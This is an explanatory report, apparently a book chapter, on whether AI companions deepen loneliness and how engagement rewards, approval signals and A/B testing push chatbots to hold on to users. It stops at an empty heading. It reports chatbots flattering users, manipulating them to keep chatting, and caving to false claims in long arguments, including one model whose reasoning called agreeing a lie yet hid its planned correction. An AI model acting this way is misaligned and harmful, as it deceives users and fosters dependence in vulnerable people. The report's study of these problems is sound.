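People with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Their well-being may have been lower before they started using the companions. Even so, developers checking for harm should look among isolated people who confide in a chatbot, rather than at the average user.

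### Wanting to return without liking it more

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out or continue). The two usually go together, but people can want something without liking it, as when someone keeps scrolling through a feed that has become boring. Time spent and return visits are closer to measures of wanting than of liking.

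Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether liking and wanting separate when a chatbot tries to build a relationship. They used Llama-3.1-70B, whose internal workings researchers can inspect and change. They found a direction in its internal activity for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming feelings and showing an interest in the user's life. They then added a multiple of that direction, λ, to the model's internal state as it wrote. Positive values of λ made the chatbot more relationship-seeking, and negative values made it cooler and more formal.

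In the main trial, researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five chatbot versions, with λ ranging from −1 to 1, and to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British policy debates. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, as ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the cooler ones. People felt better right after talking to the relationship-seeking versions, but that effect also shrank over the month.

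Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Each week the researchers asked people how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Those with the warm versions scored six points higher on average, and their sadness rose faster. At the end of the month, they also scored nearly six points higher on interest in seeking AI companionship in future. The researchers let everyone choose whether to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time, and 44 percent did. In a separate study, people who had talked to it only once, a month earlier, were about half as likely to say goodbye.

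So wanting did differ from liking, but only slightly. The warm versions became less engaging by about 0.17 points a session, or about three points over the month, but people still found them more engaging than the cool versions at the end. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people may feel sad about losing any routine they are used to. The researchers also paid people to attend the sessions, so it is unclear how often they would have come back by choice.

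When Kirk and colleagues looked at individuals, they found that wanting rose while liking fell for 23 percent of participants. They treat this pattern as a sign that dependency may be forming. They estimate that one more person showed it for every 23 who used a warm version rather than a cool one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. These figures describe only the direction in which ratings moved, so a person could show the pattern without being harmed.

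A month of using the warm versions brought no measurable improvement in emotional health, loneliness or social connection compared with the cool ones. After the month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had a single conversation, the emotional group was no worse off, while the political group had improved. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm but lacked a benefit that the political ones had. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to a single conversation or a month of them, so this comparison is less reliable.

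Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5), and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like one with a λ of about 0.28. Relationship-seeking had increased year by year across the 100 models they tested, which suggests that commercial chatbots were moving towards the peak.

### Does a chatbot take time from other people?

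A chatbot could leave people worse off even if every conversation were pleasant, because time spent with it might replace time with family or friends. Researchers call this social displacement.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented or imitated characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later, and they confided in them more. Those with heavier use at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

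Heavier chatbot use was linked to lower well-being through less time with people, but this indirect link was very small. In one of the models, each standard deviation of heavier use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person, and each additional standard deviation of time in person went with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being for each standard deviation of heavier use.

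The study also can't show that chatbot use came first. The researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, so a user might have turned to Character.AI after her friends moved away. Nearly two thirds of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website, and the heaviest users were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but they still don't know what happened to the people who dropped out.

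The strongest evidence for displacement comes from an experiment that took chatbots away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the main assistants and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages.

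The people who gave up AI for two weeks ended up 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the study ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working didn't change significantly.

About 84 percent of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants wrote that, without AI, they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. An assistant can therefore displace human contact even when conversations are short, and ending chats promptly wouldn't prevent that. For example, a woman who gets a good recipe from ChatGPT in thirty seconds may miss a phone call with her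 sister.

The effect on loneliness was small, about a third of the smallest effect the researchers had planned their sample to detect, although repeated surveys made their estimates more precise. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. In the one-day group, 26 percent dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus. Adjusting for the dropouts gave similar results. The researchers also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would tend to leave out those most attached to it.

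People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but heavier daily users didn't benefit more than lighter ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people build the assistant into more of their routines over time. If so, a few minutes a day over several years could change someone's social life more than a month of long chats, and a limit on daily minutes would leave much of the problem unsolved.

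This is also the only trial described here that covers the assistants people were using in 2026. The others used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or older models, and newer models may affect people differently. However, this trial removed every kind of assistant at once, so it can't show whether any particular model or habit caused the effect.

Chatbot use might also make human company less satisfying before it reduces the time people spend in it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of GPT-4o that agreed with users, stayed neutral or challenged them, in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. People with the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. They spent no less time with other people, so a study that only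 counted hours with friends would have missed the difference. The difference is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow over years.

### What companion users write and say

Researchers can't easily assign people to spend a year with an AI companion, so some study people who already have one. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues analysed public Reddit posts by 1,984 Replika users. They compared each person's posts from the year before their first post in a Replika forum with those from the year after. They did the same for similar people who discussed general-purpose chatbots, voice assistants or neither.

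After joining the forums, Replika users wrote more about relationships, but their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Relative to the comparison groups, the share of posts that a classifier marked as lonely rose by about half a percentage point, and the share marked as suicidal rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

The researchers matched people on their earlier posts and used a difference-in-differences comparison, as the economists who studied 988 did. But someone may install Replika because a relationship has just ended, and the break-up would make their later posts lonelier. Joining a forum where people discuss loneliness could also change what someone writes about without changing how they feel. The results are a reason for concern, but they don't establish that Replika caused the distress.

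The researchers also interviewed 18 users of companion apps. Many had started using them when they were lonely, grieving or going through a break-up. One, whose partner had died, chose a celebrity character on Character.AI who seemed to share the partner's positive outlook. Others used companions to rehearse difficult conversations, such as one with a supervisor. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, thinks constant support from a companion makes human relationships seem more demanding, and that people eventually stop reaching out. The interviews make that plausible, but they can't show how often it happens.

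The most troubling accounts come from people who describe themselves as addicted. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries and sorted most of them into three types. In 125 entries, people had become absorbed in role-playing stories. In 86, they had become strongly attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner. Another 13 described what the researchers call epistemic rabbit holes, in which the pursuit of information drew people in.

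Symptoms appeared in 197 of the entries. More than half of these described the chatbot dominating the person's thoughts, about a third described conflict with work, study or other parts of life, and 23 percent described failed attempts to cut down. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and wrote that doing anything else made their chest hurt. Character.AI has also warned people on its account-deletion screen that they would lose "the love that we shared".

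These are descriptions rather than diagnoses, and the researchers found them by searching for words such as "addiction" and "obsession". They therefore can't show how common the problem is or whether the chatbot caused it. Many of the writers had other difficulties, including excessive daydreaming that began before they used a chatbot. Some had also benefited, including one who wrote that a "comfort bot" had helped them to seek medical care. But people's accounts of repeatedly trying and failing to stop are much better evidence that they don't endorse their use than any count of hours.

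### What each kind of study can show about dependence

| Design | Examples | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-session experiment | De Freitas and colleagues | Whether a chat relieves loneliness straight away | Whether dependence develops later |
| Trial of different chatbots over several weeks | Fang and colleagues; Kirk and colleagues | Whether a feature such as voice or warmth increases attachment | What happens when people choose their own hours for months or years |
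| Trial that takes AI away | Zhao and colleagues | How existing users' lives change without it | Which kind of use was responsible, or how people unwilling to stop would fare |
| Repeated surveys over a year | Folk and Dunn; Zhang and colleagues | Whether use and loneliness rise together and, with enough surveys, which tends to come first | Whether another event caused both |
| Matched comparison of online posts | Yuan and colleagues | How people's language changes after they join a companion forum | Whether the companion or a recent loss caused the change |
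| Analysis of a company's records | OpenAI | How rare emotional use is and how few people account for it | Whether those people are better or worse off |
| Self-reports of addiction | Shen and colleagues | What dependence feels like, and how people try to stop | How common it is, or what caused it |

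## How can training teach a model to hold on to users?

Researchers haven't settled whether chatbots make their heaviest users lonelier, but detailed accounts of two companies' methods show how a developer could end up with a chatbot that holds on to people. Chai rewarded replies that kept users talking. OpenAI rewarded replies that users approved of, and released a version of ChatGPT that had done well in tests of how often people came back.

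### A reward for continuing the conversation

Chai's app was one of the six in the Harvard audit of farewells. Chai's researchers described an early version of their training in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The work is dated, since it used a small model called GPT-J, and Chai's current app may work quite differently.

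Paying people to rate tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so the researchers based their labels on what users did. They labelled a reply engaging if the user kept talking after it and unengaging if the conversation stopped there. They trained a reward model on millions of these examples to estimate how likely a user was to continue. When someone sent a message, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies, usually four, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

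Under this labelling, when a user says goodnight and the chatbot says goodnight back, the chatbot's reply counts as a failure because the conversation ends. A reply that draws another message counts as a success, even if the message is "I really have to go".

The researchers ran A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare what they do. They report that their method lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent. In one 30-day test, they compared three reward models with having none:

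| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative, so if 100 users in a group would have returned anyway, a 12.1 percent gain means about 112 did.

Rewarding the model when users continued the conversation lengthened chats the most, but rewarding it for replies that users were content to keep brought back about twice as many extra people. Each return figure has a wide margin of error, roughly 4.5 points. Still, the test suggests that conversation length is a poor measure of success even for a company that cares only about keeping its customers.

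Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating, and they treat the extra talk as a sign of enjoyment. They didn't measure whether users were later glad they had talked longer, or how the users fared.

The method doesn't seem to have made Chai's farewells unusually manipulative, since its app had the lowest rate in the audit among the five that used such tactics. Chai may have changed its training by then, or a general reward for continuing may have little effect on farewells, because most people leave without saying goodbye and the reward model would be trained on few examples.

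The researchers had also trained the chatbot on novels, after finding that training on ordinary conversations made it bland. The reward model was therefore selecting from replies already influenced by fiction. Imitation and reward can both shape a chatbot's replies in this way, which makes it harder to tell which one made a particular reply clingy.

### Two goodbyes with the same score

A developer might respond by removing the reward for longer chats. An invented example shows why that isn't enough.

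Suppose one user types goodnight after an evening of small talk, and another, who hinted at suicide earlier in the conversation, types goodbye. In each chat, the assistant can end the conversation or continue it. Suppose also that users' ratings and the number of further messages are the same in both chats, and that the developer may add 0.05 to the score for each further message.

| Reply | Rating | Further messages | Score without the bonus | Score with the bonus |
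|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Continue | 0.55 | 3.6 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The bonus makes training favour continuing both chats, and the first user loses sleep. Without the bonus, training favours ending both, and the assistant lets the second user go without asking whether she is safe.

Adjusting the bonus doesn't help. Continuing wins in both chats whenever the bonus is more than about 0.015 per message (0.05 divided by 3.4). A penalty for long conversations would only make closing win by more. No rule that uses only ratings and length can separate the two cases, because those numbers are the same in both.

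The assistant can see that only one of the two conversations contains a hint of suicide. But training will teach it to act on that hint only if doing so changes the score. Real ratings might differ a little between the two cases, since a frightened user might be grateful for a question about her safety, or might resent it and press thumbs-down. Information about how each user was doing afterwards would distinguish the cases, and a later section discusses how training could use it.

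### When a longer session means a better one

Even a company that wanted only to benefit its users could make this mistake. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest eats nearly all of them. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping somebody would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely have assumed that the guest wanted more.

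Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model concerns social media feeds, but it also fits a chat if each exchange of messages counts as one item. In the model, the user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, and if it does, the user takes one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

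The reflective side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, the reflective side still has something to gain with probability q. Staying also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing, such as sleeping.

A session therefore has two parts. In the first, the user has on average 1/(1 − q) items that she wants on reflection, and each leaves her better off by v − W. In the second, she has had enough but her impulsive side carries on for an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs her W. Adding the two parts gives:

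Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. In one chat, q is 6/7 and p is 0, so the user has seven exchanges, wants all of them and gets a benefit of 3.5. In another, q is 0.8 and p is 2/3, so the user has five exchanges she wants and two she doesn't. Her benefit is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. Both chats last seven exchanges, so a company that looks only at length can't tell them apart.

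If the company makes the second chat still more moreish and changes nothing else, sessions get longer. When they reach an average of 7.5 exchanges, the user's benefit falls to zero, and beyond that point she stops using the product. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit. The company would see use rise steadily and then collapse, with no warning in the session data.

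More engagement does mean more benefit when it comes from the first part of the session, as when better content gives the user more of what she wants. Some extra moreishness can also be worthwhile if it comes with enough extra value, as it might with a very funny writer.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the longest sessions can fail to be the best ones for users for only two reasons. The content that produces the longest sessions may be more moreish than the content that benefits users most. Or it may keep the reflective side interested for longer while giving less value per item, like a series of long instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that spread a simple answer over six replies would have this second fault, even though it wouldn't be appealing to the user's impulses.

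Maximising length is nearly harmless if neither problem is serious. If moreishness never exceeds α, and the average value of the content stays within β of some typical value v₀, the user loses at most 2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α), where T is the average session length that would benefit her most. This loss approaches zero as α and β do. Both might be close to zero for a tool that people use only to fill in tax forms, but not for a companion app that ends every reply with a hook.

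The model is limited when applied to chatbots because it assumes that the user can foresee her own weakness and will stay away once visits do her more harm than good. The accounts from users who tried and failed to cut down suggest that not everyone manages this.

The model also treats W, the value of leaving, as known and fixed. That is reasonable for the user who said goodnight, since she is going to bed. But the assistant does not know what the user who has hinted at suicide will do after leaving, and it needs to find out.

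### A reward for replies that people like

Developers can also train a model on approval, which may be unrelated to how long people stay. This risks sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them. In the best-documented case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering such things as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary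 reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.10 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.30 higher on thumbs-up. If thumbs-up makes up a fifth of the total, the frank reply scores 0.02 higher overall. If it makes up two fifths, the flattering reply scores 0.06 higher. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the users and the primary signal haven't changed.

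By OpenAI's account, besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's testers had also found this version too eager to keep the conversation going. A reward for approval can therefore produce some of the same behaviour as a reward for length.

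OpenAI had been using its customers' preferences before April. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described thumbs-up feedback as a normal part of how it shapes its models, and blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. ChatGPT also showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on those choices. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept relying on the method because users liked the results, even though some staff had warned against overusing it.

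### How much of the flattery comes from approval?

Sycophancy has sources other than users' approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of their training. Such models first learn to predict text, then go through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train them on example answers, and then learn from preferences. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores after fine-tuning were already at least 92 percent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

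On a test of how often a model echoes the user's opinions, Tülu 3 scored 72 percent before fine-tuning, 85 percent after it and 92 percent after preference training. Fine-tuning raised SmolLM3's score from 71 to 92 percent, and preference training didn't change it.

One of the three tests, called ELEPHANT, scores replies partly on whether they validate the user's feelings. *FIGS* (2026), a rival test, warns that this scoring counts appropriate warmth towards sycophancy and makes removing it look like the best policy. A developer who trained a model only to lower that score might make it worse at comforting people. But the other two tests don't measure warmth, and they also show that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training.

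Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than users' preferences. That seems right for the models they tested, which have three to eight billion parameters. But their finding doesn't rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI made a fully trained model noticeably worse with an update, and its staff traced the change largely to how they had weighted users' feedback.

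### Releasing the version that people use more

A company can select for a model that holds on to users even if its reward signals don't measure how much people use the product. It can do this by building several versions, testing them on users and releasing the one they use most. Chai's app chose among candidate replies in much the same way, but a choice between versions affects every conversation.

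For the April update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety, and then ran an A/B test. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

HH did less well in OpenAI's "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, and staff set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no formal test for sycophancy that could have confirmed the complaint. The company gave HH's good numbers more weight than a few people's impressions.

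OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough complaints to change the model's written instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. In the blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) judged that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

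The rollback removed only the latest update. It restored a version from late March, which was one of the recent updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. It remained the default for hundreds of millions of people until the less flattering GPT-5 replaced it in August.

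Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that when OpenAI began tracking how often people used it, in early 2023, some colleagues asked why that was important. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure. In October, after some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. He announced a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

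This shows that usage figures were part of the decision, but not that they settled it. Users also said they preferred HH, and OpenAI gives more weight in its account to testers having liked it. Some of the employees spoke anonymously. Even so, a company that sets a target for daily users and chooses between versions partly by whether users return daily will tend to choose the version people find harder to leave.

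### The case for trusting return visits

Product teams have good reasons to track whether people come back. Users can switch to a competitor in a minute, so many of those who stay presumably get something from the product. Other ways to judge a model also have faults. Ratings reward flattery, surveys reach few people, and vibe checks rely on the taste of a few employees rather than the wishes of hundreds of millions of users.

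Part of this argument is supported by the model of the two-sided user, in which the impulsive side can prolong a session but the reflective side decides whether to start one. Return visits should therefore be better evidence of value than long sessions. Chai's results are consistent with this, since the reward that brought back the most users wasn't the one that lengthened chats the most.

There is also evidence that flattery doesn't always make users like a chatbot more. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions on matters such as investments and gifts to strangers, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable.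 They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though that result was statistically weak.

The researchers then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that models may already flatter people about as much as people like. If so, competition for users would limit flattery rather than steadily increase it.

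But these people wanted help with a decision, and someone who wants company may respond differently. HH, after all, won on daily returns. A brief test can also favour a version whose appeal fades. In the four-week trial of warmer and cooler chatbots, a test of only a few days would have recorded the warm versions' early appeal and missed most of the attachment that followed.

The retirement of GPT-4o shows how hard it is to interpret users' loyalty to a model. When OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model in February 2026, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users were still choosing it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. Many protested, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. They may have valued something that OpenAI's tests didn't measure, or they may have become dependent on the model, and the number of daily visits can't show which.

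Return visits are fair evidence that an assistant helps someone who uses it for spreadsheets and recipes, but much weaker evidence that it helps someone who is attached to it. A company should at least check whether an increase in daily use comes mainly from people who confide in the assistant.

### What happens in long chats

Keeping a user talking also matters because models can behave worse as a conversation goes on. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this for sycophancy in *SPINE*. They had one AI model play a user who is certain of a false claim and keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. They counted the tested model as collapsed when it stated the false claim as true in its own voice. In a second set of conversations, the user took a stereotype for granted.

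| Model | False claim: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. DeepSeek's model correctly said that the sensors detect metal, and it held to that until the twelfth turn, when it agreed with the user. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct answer in 50 to 89 percent of the cases they analysed where a model gave in. This suggests a tendency to please more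 than a lack of knowledge.

These percentages can only rise with length, because each conversation ends at its first collapse, so a rise doesn't show that later turns are more dangerous than early ones. For GPT-5.6 Terra and false claims, they don't seem to be. About a quarter of the conversations collapsed in the first five turns, and about a quarter of the remainder in the next five. After that, between 11 and 17 percent of the remaining conversations collapsed in each further five turns. Long arguments may cause many of the collapses simply by giving the model more chances to fail, though the questions that survived may also have been the easier ones.

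Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88 percent of a sample of its verdicts. The finding most relevant to lonely or distressed users is that emotional appeals were the most effective tactic, weakening the model's position in 44.3 percent of the turns that used them. A user who insists that nobody would miss him would be making an emotional appeal, though Tang and colleagues didn't test that case.

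Safeguards for people at risk of suicide can also weaken. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself after months of talking to ChatGPT about suicide, sued OpenAI. The company then acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

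A test that sends a model a single alarming message won't find this fault. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) argues that the risk often involves no single obvious violation, and that a user can gradually come to depend on a chatbot through repeated empathy and comfort. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) similarly criticizes tests that use isolated messages from a user who is losing touch with reality.

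OpenAI has since reported, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), that new training improved safe responses by 50 percent in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. It tested the model on difficult cases in which the danger became clear only over time. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 60 to 90 percent or from 20 to 30. When there is a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can also now draw on short notes about earlier conversations, so it can take into account on Tuesday that a user hinted at suicide on Monday.

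In the broadest outside test, models did better at responding to danger than at asking about it. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) ran 125 combinations of model, instructions and settings through 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, most of them involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. An AI judge, which the researchers had checked against clinicians' ratings, scored the replies. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for exploring the risk, which includes asking about the person's circumstances and what might protect them. The weakest combination scored 22.1 for exploring the risk.

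If an assistant offers twenty turns of sympathy without asking the questions a crisis counsellor asks early on, it has little basis for deciding what to do when the user says goodbye. Training that rewards longer chats wouldn't correct this, because sympathy alone may keep the user typing.

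## What do developers' rules and the law say about prolonging or ending a chat?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, which now include rules against holding on to users. Lawmakers in the United States, Europe and China have begun to write their own rules, mostly to protect children. Most of these rules date from 2025 or 2026, and they cover prolonging a chat in much more detail than ending one.

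### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should follow instructions, handle conflicting ones and behave safely. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one part, "No other objectives", as a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI added that part in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October it added "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language or behaviour that could isolate people or make them rely emotionally on the assistant. This section applies even if the user thinks of the assistant as a companion.

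OpenAI gives every rule in the Spec a level of authority. "Respect real-world ties" has the highest level, called root, so neither users nor the companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override it. A company could give the model a new name and a flirtatious tone, but under the Spec it couldn't instruct the model to make people dependent on it.

The commitment on time is looser than it looks, because it rules out only time that doesn't benefit the user. That is sensible in principle, since the length of a chat is a poor measure of harm. But for now, OpenAI decides which hours were beneficial. The company could defend almost any rise in use by pointing out that people came back, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the extra time didn't benefit them.

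OpenAI also says that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so it doesn't cover notifications or sales targets. In October 2025, a month after the Spec's "No other objectives" rule appeared, an OpenAI memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent. That goal is compatible with the rule if OpenAI pursued it without tuning replies to bring people back, but not if the company again chose between versions of a model partly by how often users returned, as it had done that April.

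OpenAI doesn't claim that its models already follow the Spec. It usually writes the rules to be up to three months ahead of what the models do, and it gives several reasons a model might not follow them. Training may not have caught up with a new rule, or may have accidentally taught the model the opposite, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug. A model can also give the right replies during training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

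OpenAI has published test scenarios meant to cover as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of examples. A few examples may be enough to show whether a model gives a straight answer, but emotional reliance builds over weeks of replies that each look harmless.

There is some evidence of improvement. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, according to Search Engine Journal. The company reported that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 led to 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. The figures come from OpenAI's own tests and from clinicians who reviewed replies for it. They measure what the model wrote, so they can't show whether anyone became less dependent.

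### Break reminders

In August 2025 OpenAI began using a pop-up to ask ChatGPT users during long sessions, "is this a good time for a break?" The user can press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful".

The pop-up works much like the pre-closings that Schegloff and Sacks described. It gives the user a chance to stop without having to raise the subject, and it leaves the decision to her. But neither button is labelled as a way to stop, so a user who wants to leave has to tell OpenAI that the chat was helpful or close the window.

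A reminder triggered by the length of a session doesn't adapt to what the user is discussing. It could interrupt someone just as she is about to mention suicide, when a counsellor would never suggest a break. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear, but it gave no figures in its announcement on whether people who see them stop sooner or are glad they did.

OpenAI has gone further for teenagers. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, such as encouraging offline relationships and urging a teenager at imminent risk to contact emergency services or a crisis line. In August 2026 the company launched a separate mode, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which turns on automatically when a user gives an age under 18 or the system estimates one. In this mode the model shouldn't use romantic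 language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, it also shouldn't call itself a friend, and break reminders will appear more often than for adults.

These rules would forbid most of the pleading in the Harvard audit, because a chatbot that begs a teenager not to leave because it needs her is implying that it has feelings. That reasoning doesn't apply to the curiosity hook, the most effective tactic. Even a search engine could show a teaser like "one more thing" without implying that it has feelings. OpenAI treated the hook as a matter of style in its March 2026 update, which reduced teasers in ChatGPT's answers.

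Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also set quiet hours and receive a notification in some high-risk situations. Quiet hours from eleven at night will probably help a teenager sleep, but they could also leave her without the assistant when she wants to tell it something she hasn't told anyone. That is a reason for the app to show a crisis number even when the chat is closed.

Torney and Radesky conclude in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, that a distinct experience for minors is the right direction but that OpenAI now needs to supply evidence that its safeguards work. That is fair. The teen mode also depends on the system recognising a teenager, although OpenAI has said it will apply the under-18 settings when it isn't confident of someone's age.

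### Anthropic's constitution

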